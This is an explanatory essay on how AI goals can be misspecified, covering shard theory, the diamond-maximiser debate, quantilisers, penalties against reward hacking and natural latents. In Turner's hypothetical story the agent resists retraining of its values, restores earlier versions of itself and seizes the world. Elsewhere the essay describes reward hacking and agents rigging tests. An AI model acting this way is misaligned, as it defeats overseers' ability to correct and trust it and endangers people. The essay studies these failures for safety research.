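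One agent might want diamonds, while another might want an evaluator, perhaps part of its own network, to give its plans a high diamond rating. De Blanc made a similar distinction between goals about the world and goals about an input signal. A commenter objected that useful systems have to plan, so researchers will need a way to let them plan safely. Turner replied that he objected only to agents that optimise an evaluator's output instead of valuing diamonds, not to planning itself.

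But an agent that wants diamonds still has to judge which plans lead to them, and a search could exploit errors in that judgement too. Turner's answer relies on shard theory, his account of values. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions, or shards, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have thousands of them. One makes the person reach for candy in plain view, another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry, and another makes them salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still value candy.

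None of these influences assigns a number to every possible future, so Turner thinks the person contains nothing for a search to maximise. A search for whatever most strongly activates the candy influences would probably find some bizarre stimulus instead of a life with plenty of candy, even though the person really does like candy. Turner concludes that values can guide someone well without being right about every imaginable case.

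The candy example shows that a value can survive gaps, but designers have more reason to fear a value that attaches to the wrong thing. One critic imagined trainers who reward an agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks because those thoughts happened to produce diamonds. The agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz, even if no part of it fooled another.

### Avoiding self-deception

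Turner's other argument concerns agents that can think about their own thinking. When people choose the option they rate highest, they tend to choose one they have overrated, a bias called the optimiser's curse. Turner doubts that anyone can avoid it completely, but he thinks its severity depends on which options the agent considers. A researcher choosing between three projects might misjudge one because of a bad mood, which would do little harm. It would be far worse to think through a plan that involved simulating a superintelligence, which then persuaded the agent that the plan would make lots of diamonds. An agent that can predict the results of its own deliberations would foresee that thinking through such a plan leads to fewer diamonds than improving its methods of synthesising them, so it would not start.

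Vivek Hebbar put a similar idea more formally in a comment that Turner quotes. Let $U$ be what the agent ultimately wants and $E$ its own fallible estimate of $U$. Suppose the agent uses $E$ to evaluate the plan "search widely and carry out whatever scores highest on $E$". If it knows that $E$ contains errors, it will expect the search to find something with high $E$ and low $U$, so it rates the plan low and does not search.

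Turner doubts that people have any $U$ beyond their many small influences, but without one it is harder to say what an agent would recognise as an error. A critic told him that an agent may see no errors in its own values, yet from a human point of view it is still searching for cases where its values differ from people's. Turner compared this to a child who likes mocha when the parent likes latte. He said the child isn't searching for ways to differ from the parent, and that even if the child were, this would not be the optimiser's curse. He seems right on both counts, but the child would still order mocha even if the parent wanted him to order latte. Likewise, an agent that counts moissanite as diamond doesn't deceive itself by making moissanite, so reflection gives it no reason to stop.

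Turner also sketched a program for an agent of this kind. It starts from a plan to do nothing and uses its world model to generate five modifications at a time. It adopts a modification if its diamond shard rates the predicted results above those of the current plan, and continues until it finds no improvement. (As printed, the program evaluates the old plan instead of the modified one, presumably by mistake.) This agent still searches for plans with higher scores. If it is safer than an agent that compares every possible plan, the main reason is that its world model tends to generate ordinary modifications.

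### From the first reward to a settled goal

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how training might produce an agent that wants diamonds. Turner presents it as a story with invented details, and he thought language models were more likely to lead to general intelligence than the robot in the story.

Pretraining should give the robot a concept of diamond. The robot then learns to move by imitating people in a simulation, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them. Next, its trainers begin the rewards and penalties described earlier. The things it must not approach include a sapphire, five chairs and a shiny white object. Since the network already has the concept of diamond, the simplest change that fits these rewards should be to learn a rule such as "if a diamond is near, approach it". The trainers could also inspect the network and choose scenes in which only its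 diamond feature separates the rewarded objects from the rest. The dispute over mislabelled stones concerned this stage.

Turner thinks the agent can't yet game the process, because it knows nothing about its own training. He also thinks nobody has to decide which impurities or arrangements of atoms count, because the agent steers towards typical diamonds.

The tasks then become harder, from simple mazes to difficult games of chess, and each ends with a diamond and a reward. The agent develops other shards, such as ones for playing games and gaining power, but the diamond shard grows most because a diamond accompanies every reward. To make the agent care about quantity, the trainers penalise it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which yields 2.5 on average.

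Eventually the agent starts to model itself, because its own behaviour affects what it will observe. Turner illustrates this with someone who wants pretzels only when they are in sight. A person who doesn't know this about themselves will wrongly predict that they can walk past a bag without eating any. The agent also learns how training changes its values. If it mainly wants diamonds by then, it will resist changes that would make it want them less. It can test each update on a copy of itself and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong.

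In the last stage, the agent's shards still conflict. It might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss a chance to acquire 100 others elsewhere. It could have both by collecting the distant diamonds first, so it reconciles its shards in a single utility function in which diamonds count heavily. By then the agent is also taking over the world and killing everyone. Turner allows this because he is only testing whether the agent goes on to make diamonds.

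Turner lists an ontological crisis among the open questions about the story. The agent may begin by thinking of itself as a robot and later discover that it is a program running on many servers. It is unclear what "being near diamonds" would then mean to it.

The story also requires early lessons to shape later ones. A commenter doubted that they would in very large networks, where each training update changes the network less. The commenter thought it too good to be true that training would depart from ideal Bayesian learning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner answered that something seeming too good to be true doesn't cause it to fail. He added that training can only reinforce what the agent happens to try, so it isn't an intelligent search for the behaviour with the highest reward.

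### Would reflection settle on diamonds?

Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot that walks to diamonds but never learns to think. Harder tasks would teach it to think, he said, but would also encourage goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner pointed out that his story already included harder tasks and accepted that the agent would acquire other goals.

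Soares also expected training to produce several goals, about glittering things, cut stones and being close to diamonds, rather than a goal about diamonds. Turner agreed this was one of the main ways his own story could fail. But he asked why these goals should replace the one about diamonds instead of existing alongside it, and thought fairly simple measures might be enough.

Soares's most serious objection was that nobody can predict which goals will survive reflection. Many people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one but could still drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed this inconsistency, they might come to care more about distant victims, or less about those in front of them. The strength of a feeling doesn't determine whether it survives either. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only faint unease about it may still decide on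 reflection to stop.

Turner replied that an agent that decides mostly by counting diamonds would reject any utility function that led to few diamonds. He thought a person's pleasure in mockery might lose out because it directly opposes other values active when the person reflects. Goals about diamonds and staples compete only for materials, so an agent could satisfy both, perhaps by using each comet for whichever product it suits better.

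This reply is convincing if the goal about diamonds is strong when the agent reflects, but Soares doubted that it would be. One commenter expected reflection to favour the goals most closely tied to planning, such as gaining power or doing science. The agent might regard its pull towards diamonds the way people regard an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it. Another commenter suggested training the agent for reflection too, by rewarding it when it decides, on reflection, to pursue diamonds.

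Commenters also looked to human evolution for evidence. One noted that people with more knowledge and power still have children, although their motives are a jumble of drives. By that reasoning, a jumble of drives could also be enough for Turner, who only wants the agent to make a great many diamonds. Another commenter answered that people tend to have fewer children as education and incomes rise, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leaves no descendants.

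In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, Soares explains that the diamond maximiser was meant to test whether anyone could build a mind that cleanly pursues one chosen objective. He expects the first such minds to be a mess of interconnected parts with no distinct place for a goal, and he thinks researchers would learn almost nothing about that challenge by training one to care a little about diamonds in some contexts. A commenter described how such a mess might sort itself out, using the example of an agent that wants water and learns that hydrogen has a light and a heavy form. The agent might alternate between making light and heavy water, settle on heavy water alone, or make some of each, and its designers would not control which.

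Turner had not claimed to solve Soares's problem. In December 2022 he added a note to his proposal stressing that it did not aim at a maximiser, which he considered unnatural and extremely hard to build. He also criticised Yudkowsky's easier version of the task, which gives the agent unlimited computing power and no need to think about itself. He thought these simplifications might make the problem unsolvable, because only an agent that thinks about its own thinking can avoid plans that would fool it.

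### Diamonds and liemonds

In February 2023, LessWrong users argued over whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems have to withstand an adversary. The person who raised the question could not see where an adversary would come from if nobody had built a hostile system. One participant answered that the agent's own planning would be the adversary.

The participant imagined fake diamonds called liemonds. The agent's world model can tell them from diamonds, since it knows how to make each, but its value function gives both the same score. The agent considers whether to simulate another superintelligence, research diamonds or research liemonds. As Turner would predict, it rejects the simulation because the other superintelligence might fool it. It then picks liemonds because it can make far more of them with the same resources. The agent has made no mistake by its own standards and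 has no reason to regret the choice.

A defender of Turner's view replied that the agent uses its planner to get diamonds, not to find the highest possible value, and that it relies on the methods and associations that led to diamonds during training. If it needs to know more, it will look up how to make diamonds, which will teach it little about liemonds. It would accept a liemond if somebody offered one but would have no reason to invent one. Each real diamond would also strengthen the habits that led to it.

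The critic thought this underestimated a capable agent. A person who has only ever saved the lives of people with living bodies can still conclude that they would save many more by freezing heads so that a computer can later run the minds. An agent might extend its goal to liemonds in a similar way. Habits that block most such lines of thought might reduce the number available from, for example, 1,000 to 5, but a good planner is skilled at finding rare options like these.

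The defender's best argument is that an agent could treat its concept as a guess about what "diamond" refers to and correct the guess as it learns. That agent would reject liemonds once it understood them. But its goal would have to change with what it learns, and nothing in the liemond case guarantees that. The systems METR found reward hacking acted against what they knew users wanted, although training may just have given them a habit of exploiting tests.

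Another critic of Turner gave a less contrived example. In it, an agent that really wants diamonds finds a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the stones. The agent runs so many factories that even a saving of 0.001% matters, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be. Each further saving may raise the question again. Turner answered that such an agent might stumble on errors but would try to avoid them, whereas an agent that wanted high ratings would seek them out. Although that difference is real, the first agent would still have to harden its concept of diamond, and would do so by its own standards rather than its designers'.

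### Which agents need a hardened concept?

The two main participants in the liemond debate agreed about one design. It considers complete histories of the world and picks history $h$ with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}},$$

where $U$ is the learned value function and $T$ is a small number. The smaller $T$ is, the more the choice favours the highest value. Both agreed that $U$ has to be right about every history in this design, because a single false positive with an enormous value would dominate the sum.

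They disagreed about agents that get their plans from a learned generator. To see what is at stake, suppose that a fraction $q$ of the generator's plans lead to liemonds and the rest to diamonds, and that every liemond plan scores $\Delta$ more than every diamond plan. If the agent weights each proposed plan by $e^{U/T}$, it will choose liemonds more often than diamonds when

$$\frac{\Delta}{T} > \ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

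If one plan in a million leads to liemonds, the right-hand side is about 13.8. An agent whose habits rarely lead it to consider liemonds is therefore safe as long as liemonds score only slightly higher. If $\Delta/T$ were 99, $q$ would have to be below about $10^{-43}$ for the agent to be safe.

That calculation assumes that the agent weighs every plan the generator could produce. If it draws only ten thousand plans, there is a 99% chance that none of them involves liemonds, however high liemonds would score. The defender argued similarly that someone who generates 10,000 realistic portraits and keeps the five that a flawed face detector rates highest will probably still have five faces. The critic replied that this is not much selection. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the answers also came from a learned generator, a language model, and choosing among enough of them still lowered the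 true score. $q$ can also rise, because an agent that asks itself for the cheapest thing it would count as a diamond will think of lookalikes much more often.

When engineers train an agent against a reward model, the training process can search out the reward model's errors even if the agent never thinks about its score. Turner distinguishes grading an agent during training from building an agent that wants high grades, and he is right that a reward need not become a goal. But training can still reinforce whatever the reward model overrates. In the critic's example, the reward model overvalues blue diamonds, so the agent might learn to favour blue and start painting stones when it finds a bucket of blue paint. The defender answered that training cannot reinforce something the agent has never done. This protects against errors far from anything the agent tries, but longer and more varied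 training will reach more of them.

Turner's case is strongest for agents whose plans come from learned habits, as he thinks people's plans mostly do. Such an agent can do well if its concept is right about the plans it tends to consider, even if the concept is wrong about others. The habits can still be wrong, as with Langosco and colleagues' agent, which kept collecting useless keys.

The agent may also replace its habits with explicit aims. One critic imagined Turner's hard-working child spending a pandemic on a tropical island, where he can put off his recorded lessons forever and his grandmother keeps baking cakes. His school habits no longer apply, so he has to adopt "working hard" as an aim and plan for it. The critic expected a superintelligent agent to turn all its habits into explicit aims, combine them into a single utility function, and then exploit that function's errors. A defender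 replied that existing habits would guide this process too, and that few people who take up a moral theory give up their ordinary values for it. Turner doesn't dispute that the change can happen, since his own story ends with a single utility function. He expects an agent that wants diamonds to carefully choose a function that still includes them, but if the agent already counted liemonds as diamonds, it would take just as much care to include liemonds.

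## Limiting the search and staying near known cases

Designers who can't be sure that their agent's concept excludes every liemond can try to rely less on the concept being right. They might have the agent count only things that closely resemble checked examples, search less hard, stay near familiar behaviour, or ask about doubtful cases. These measures don't correct the concept, but the agent should run into fewer of its errors.

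### Concepts that stay close to their examples

Yudkowsky illustrates conservative concepts with numbers in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest category that fits is all odd numbers, which includes $-1$ and $9^{999}$. The odd numbers from 3 to 19 also fit and have only nine members, while the primes from 3 to 19 have seven. The narrowest category is the four examples alone, but an agent with a goal like that could never make anything new. A conservative concept should therefore include as few cases as it can while remaining simple.

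The agent that judged the stones in its tray by sparkle was wrong about moissanite, which sparkles more than diamond. A conservative agent would accept only stones whose sparkle is within the range of the diamonds in the tray, so it would exclude moissanite even though it had never seen any. Yudkowsky's test case is a burrito that is safe to eat. An agent that has seen a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin may still accept one with ricin, and an agent that has seen both may accept one with radioactive iodine. He hopes that with a conservative concept, designers would not have to think of every poison, because their examples of safe burritos contain none.

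A commenter suggested that this was just a classifier with a large penalty for false positives. But a penalty can only act on false positives that someone has labelled. Every concept that fits the tray produces no false positives on it, so multiplying the penalty by 100 would not favour any of them over the others. Yudkowsky replied that the agent should stay close to the positive examples because the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about.

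Avoiding anything unusual would not work either, because glass is a common material and every new diamond is unusual in some respect. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that learns from 10,000 examples to make screwdrivers. It should make an average screwdriver, not a tiny, cheap one. One could train it until a second network can't distinguish its screwdrivers from the originals, but that network might detect a slightly different shade of paint that the system can't match. The concept has to allow the different paint but exclude tiny screwdrivers, and the examples alone don't determine which differences matter. Taylor and colleagues suggest compressing the examples to their most important features, but warn that the network doing the compression could be fooled too. They were unsure whether "conservative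 concept" names a single natural idea.

Yudkowsky also describes conservative planning, which restricts how the agent reaches its goal. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them even if it could build a burrito with nanomachines. A conservative concept restricts only the product, so an agent with one could still make ordinary diamonds by taking apart a city for its carbon.

A strong search can still look for the worst thing inside a conservative boundary, such as a cheap material that sparkles exactly as much as diamond. Arbital considers a stricter definition, under which an object is exceptional if it is the only accepted one with whatever special property the search was looking for. But every object the agent plans to make has the special property of having been planned, so this definition might exclude them all.

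### Choosing at random among the better plans

An agent can also keep an unreliable concept of its goal but search less hard for plans that satisfy it. Telling the agent to stop at "good enough" doesn't guarantee that it will search less hard. Taylor and colleagues point out that an agent needing a 99.9% chance of making 1,234,567 paperclips may first think of making as many as physically possible, and accept that plan because it meets the threshold.

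Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful version called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers supply a distribution $\gamma$ over actions that they trust, such as how likely a person is to take each action. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of $q$. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under $\gamma$.

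If $Q(a)$ is the chance that it picks action $a$, then $Q(a)$ is never more than $\gamma(a)/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that $a$ does, which the utility function may miss completely. The expected harm is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

Suppose that a person has a one in a million chance of taking a harmful action, and that $q = 0.01$. The worst utility function would rank all the harmful actions at the top, where they would make up one ten-thousandth of the top hundredth. The quantiliser would therefore take a harmful action with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, while a maximiser with the same utility function would certainly take one. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

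The bound is unusually general because it requires no assumptions about what the errors look like or how they relate to true value. It also applies to best-of-$n$ sampling. If a harmful action has probability $p$, the chance that it appears among $n$ samples is at most $np$, so picking the best of 100 answers also multiplies the risk by at most 100. Yet in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this kind of selection eventually lowered the true score.

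The bound protects against rare disasters but not against harms that are already common. Suppose that 2% of the stones a jeweller buys as diamonds are really moissanite. With $q = 0.01$, the bound on the agent's chance of picking moissanite is 200%, so it rules nothing out. Quantilising may leave the mistake in place, and if the agent's concept scores moissanite above diamond, every stone it picks may be moissanite.

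Repeated choices weaken the guarantee in another way. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each with a probability of 1 in 100. The person would complete all three about once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilises each step separately with $q = 0.01$ could take all three with certainty, which multiplies the risk by a million instead of a hundred. Quantilising over complete plans would restore the hundredfold limit, but the designers would need a trusted distribution over those plans.

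Taylor and colleagues regard the main problem as choosing a distribution from which a random draw is safe and a random draw from the top 1% is likely to solve the task. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, also called training a quantiliser an open problem.

### Penalties for drifting

Engineers who train language models usually limit drift with a penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $U$ the reward model's score, they train a new model $\pi$ to maximise

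$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model stays accurate on answers like the original model's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the chance of an error above a large number $x$ was about $1.1/x^3$, so an error above 1,000 turns up about once in a billion answers. Suppose the new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15, while the divergence is only about 0.15. If instead 0.001% of its answers have errors above a million, the score again rises by about 15, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. In both cases nearly all the answers are the same as before, so the model is no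 more useful than it was.

Kwa and colleagues showed that for any heavy-tailed score, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small divergence. This cannot happen with light tails. If the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 allows the average to rise by at most about 0.02. The penalty fails with heavy tails because it averages the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. Making a one-in-a-billion answer nine million times likelier gives a logarithm of only 16, and the model gives such answers only 1% of the time. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ could not make any answer more than 100 times likelier.

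They also proved that weakening the penalty eventually raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. However, they say that this independence seems to fail in practice.

To see which case applies to existing systems, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models. One, with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages written by a language model, though its scores for random text were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found a passage that scored 2.24, against a usual score of 0.33. But the language model was so unlikely to write this passage that producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of more than 13 and raised the average score by about 0.02. So these reward models probably don't have the problem. Kwa and colleagues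 warn that later sources of reward might, and note that a bounded score would prevent it; however, a bounded score can still give the maximum to a lookalike.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a penalty with a guarantee that doesn't depend on tails. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ while that policy is in charge. Rescale both so that under the base policy they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call them $\tilde z$ and $z$. Then $\tilde z = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,w$, where $w$ is an error uncorrelated with $z$. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. The average of $w$ under a new policy can be at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

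$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at $\chi^2 = 1$ must raise the true reward by at least 0.63 standard deviations. At $\chi^2 = 10$ the bound is $-0.42$, so the policy may do worse than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy during training. The multiple is larger when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that this keeps a policy with a poor proxy close to the reference.

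This penalty reacts much more strongly to rare events than the usual one. From the first heavy-tailed example above to the second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003, but $\chi^2$ would rise from about 91,000 to 91 million. Unlike the usual penalty, it also compares the situations that policies reach, as well as the actions they take. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took almost the same actions as the base policy, but it led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

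Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings where training on the proxy alone did serious damage. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic flowed freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Kullback-Leibler penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
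|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty did better everywhere, though only slightly for the language model, where the situation doesn't change between actions and the two kinds of comparison are the same. In the pandemic simulation, a Kullback-Leibler penalty on the states alone did better still, at −10.24, so comparing situations may matter more than the choice of divergence. The figures use the best penalty strength in each case, which designers could not identify without the true reward. They would also need some measurements of the true reward to estimate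 $r$. If they took those measurements with the heat probe, they would overestimate the correlation and set the penalty too low.

### Asking about doubtful cases

A drift penalty applies whether or not the concept is wrong about the new cases. If the agent could tell which cases its training did not settle, it could ask about those and proceed with the rest. Taylor and colleagues retell the story of an army neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. They want a classifier to detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and to ask about such cases.

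An active learner does this by keeping every concept that fits its labels and asking about cases where they disagree. In the stone example, 12 of the 20 kinds were labelled and 256 concepts fitted, so eight questions would be enough to identify the intended one. Real systems can't list their concepts like this. A Bayesian classifier can be unsure whether brightness matters only if it has a variable for brightness, and ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider that guarantee too weak when a single mistake could be disastrous. Conformal prediction also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which is false for an agent that seeks out cases with high scores.

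An agent could also avoid doubtful cases. In a discussion on Arbital, a commenter suggested that it should consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be one, instead of whatever is most burrito-like. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguous examples. Such an agent would make diamonds from ordinary carbon and never need to know whether carbon-14 counts. But if none of the meanings it considers is the intended one, it can be wrong even when it is certain.

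Asking also requires a concept of the people to ask. As in the earlier example of programmers made of atoms, a change of model can leave the agent unable to find them. Even without such a change, the agent might wrongly count a recording of a designer's voice, or the agreement of a designer it has misled, as an answer from the designers. If it is unsure what counts, it could ask, but then it has to know whom to ask about that. The designers could end this regress by having the agent accept only answers typed on one particular keyboard. The agent would then have a goal about an input signal, and whoever controlled the keyboard would control the agent.

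The regress is not always serious. A person who asks a colleague for advice doesn't look for the easiest thing that would count as a colleague. The danger arises mainly when approval raises the agent's score, because a search for high scores then favours easy ways to get approval. Another comment on Arbital proposes giving up on the agent's own generalisation. If "burrito" means whatever a checking process would accept, and people can run that process, then an agent that can recognise definite burritos will make them to earn its reward, and nobody needs to do separate work on conservative concepts. But the checking process then becomes the standard, including its mistakes, as with the heat probe.

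### Shutting down when the goal looks wrong

Jeremy Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) borrows a test from machine learning. Engineers hold back part of their data while training a model, then check how well the model does on it. Designers could describe a goal in more ways than necessary and hold back some of the descriptions. If the goal is hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes, the held-back conditions might be that the number of people in the house stays the same and that nothing makes a loud noise. A plan that meets these conditions without having been optimised for them is probably not exploiting a loophole. For diamonds, the designers could ask for hard carbon with four carbon neighbours per atom and hold back the X-ray pattern of a crystal, which amorphous carbon would not produce.

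An agent that knows about the test will treat it as an obstacle to get around, so Gillen builds the test into the goal. Let $g$ be the stated goal and $q$ now stand for the held-back conditions. The agent wants $g$ if $g$ is correctly specified, and otherwise wants to shut down. To check whether $g$ is correctly specified, it works out what plan it would make if it cared only about $g$ and expected no test, then checks whether that plan satisfies $q$. The agent must treat the answer as fixed, like a fact about the past, which is how Yudkowsky wanted an agent to treat the identity of its goal. As a safeguard, the designers give shutdown a higher utility, so an agent that found a way to rig the test would rig it in favour of shutting down.

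One commenter doubted that the incentive to rig the test would go away, since an agent that prefers some plan to shutting down has a reason to make that plan pass. Gillen compared the agent to a patient who may hope for a particular result from a medical test but doesn't tamper with it, because the result determines what to do next. The commenter replied that the result is useful to the agent only if it wants what the designers want. The comparison seems right for an agent that treats the answer as fixed, but Gillen concedes that specifying such a belief in an advanced system could be very difficult. He also sets aside the problem of stating the conditions in terms of the agent's model, so the proposal presupposes ontology identification.

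### The price of caution

People want powerful agents partly because they hope for solutions that nobody expects. Another commenter on Gillen's proposal argued that a clever solution and an exploited loophole have the same structure, and that people call a solution a loophole only when they dislike the result. A system that blocks one would therefore block the other. Gillen answered that a loophole exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, so adding conditions that people care about doesn't rule out anything they want. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that some conditions merely describe the solution people expect. Gillen's list for the coffee included using the kettle in the kitchen, which would rule out a better way of boiling water.

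A quantiliser's bound applies to good actions as well as harmful ones, so designers can calculate how much it limits useful discoveries. If a chemist would find a revolutionary way to make diamond once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ will find it at most once in ten million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same point about a model that imitates a good person, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Asking the model to imitate an extremely capable person makes it more likely to solve them, but the designers would then need evidence that such a person's plans are as safe as an ordinary person's.

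Many tasks don't require any discovery. People already know how to make burritos, and companies already grow diamonds, either from gas or under high pressure. An agent that ran those processes well could make a great many diamonds without any unusual plans. A conservative concept alone wouldn't prevent it from inventing a new process, as long as the diamonds resembled the ones people had checked. If a plan needs an unusual step, Yudkowsky suggests that the agent could flag it for people to review. An approved step could then count as a known case, so the range of permitted plans would grow over time, though only as reliably as people judge the steps.

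The objection has more force when the product itself has to be new. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system searching for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its designers might approve a plan to rent computers and search widely among possible remedies, but not one that spread robotic laboratories and damaged the biosphere. A cautious agent could follow the first plan, since renting computers is ordinary even if the drug it finds is new. Its concept of a cure would still be untested on that drug, so people would have to run a clinical trial, as they do for drugs that chemists discover.

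## Looking for concepts that survive a change of model

Limiting the search does not help an agent whose goal can't be expressed in its new model of the world. A quantiliser needs a utility function to rank its actions, and a conservative agent has to recognise its examples, so neither could work with a new model that had no entries for atoms. Some researchers hope the right concepts would survive such a change because any good model of the world would contain them.

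Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, consists of two claims. The first is that a short summary captures nearly everything about a physical system that matters at a distance. A jeweller, for example, can predict almost everything of interest about a diamond from its material, shape, temperature and flaws, without tracking its atoms. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use. If both claims are true, an agent could revise its model of physics and still have a concept of diamond that its designers could find.

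The way children learn words gives the hypothesis some support. A linguist who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past cannot rule out that it means undetached rabbit parts, yet babies learn new words from a handful of examples. They must have narrowed down what a word could refer to before they hear it. This shows that people share concepts, but an AI system might have very different ones.

### Natural latents

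In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a concept from its own. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two pieces of one crystal. To explain what the parts have in common, each agent infers a latent (unobserved) variable, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob.

A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Under mediation, $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the parts have in common, so someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing about one part from the other:

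$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

Under redundancy, either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. An observer can estimate the temperature from any small region of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by studying those in a distant one.

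The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, give the same probabilities to everything they might observe there, and each use a variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if $\Lambda_A$ also satisfies redundancy.

To prove this, we first assume that Alice's variable is redundant, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ as his variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if she can compute it from $X_1$, and the same argument applies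 to $X_2$.

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing one part. Both are in bits, where the result of a fair coin flip is worth one bit. The uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains for someone who knows Bob's is then at most

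$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Bob's variable is the bias. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$. Alice's variable is the majority in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always infer it, because the two majorities differ in only about 1.8% of cases, those where the bias is close to one half. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable remain. The bound on the uncertainty for someone who knows the bias is therefore about 0.12 bits, and the actual value is about 0.04 bits.

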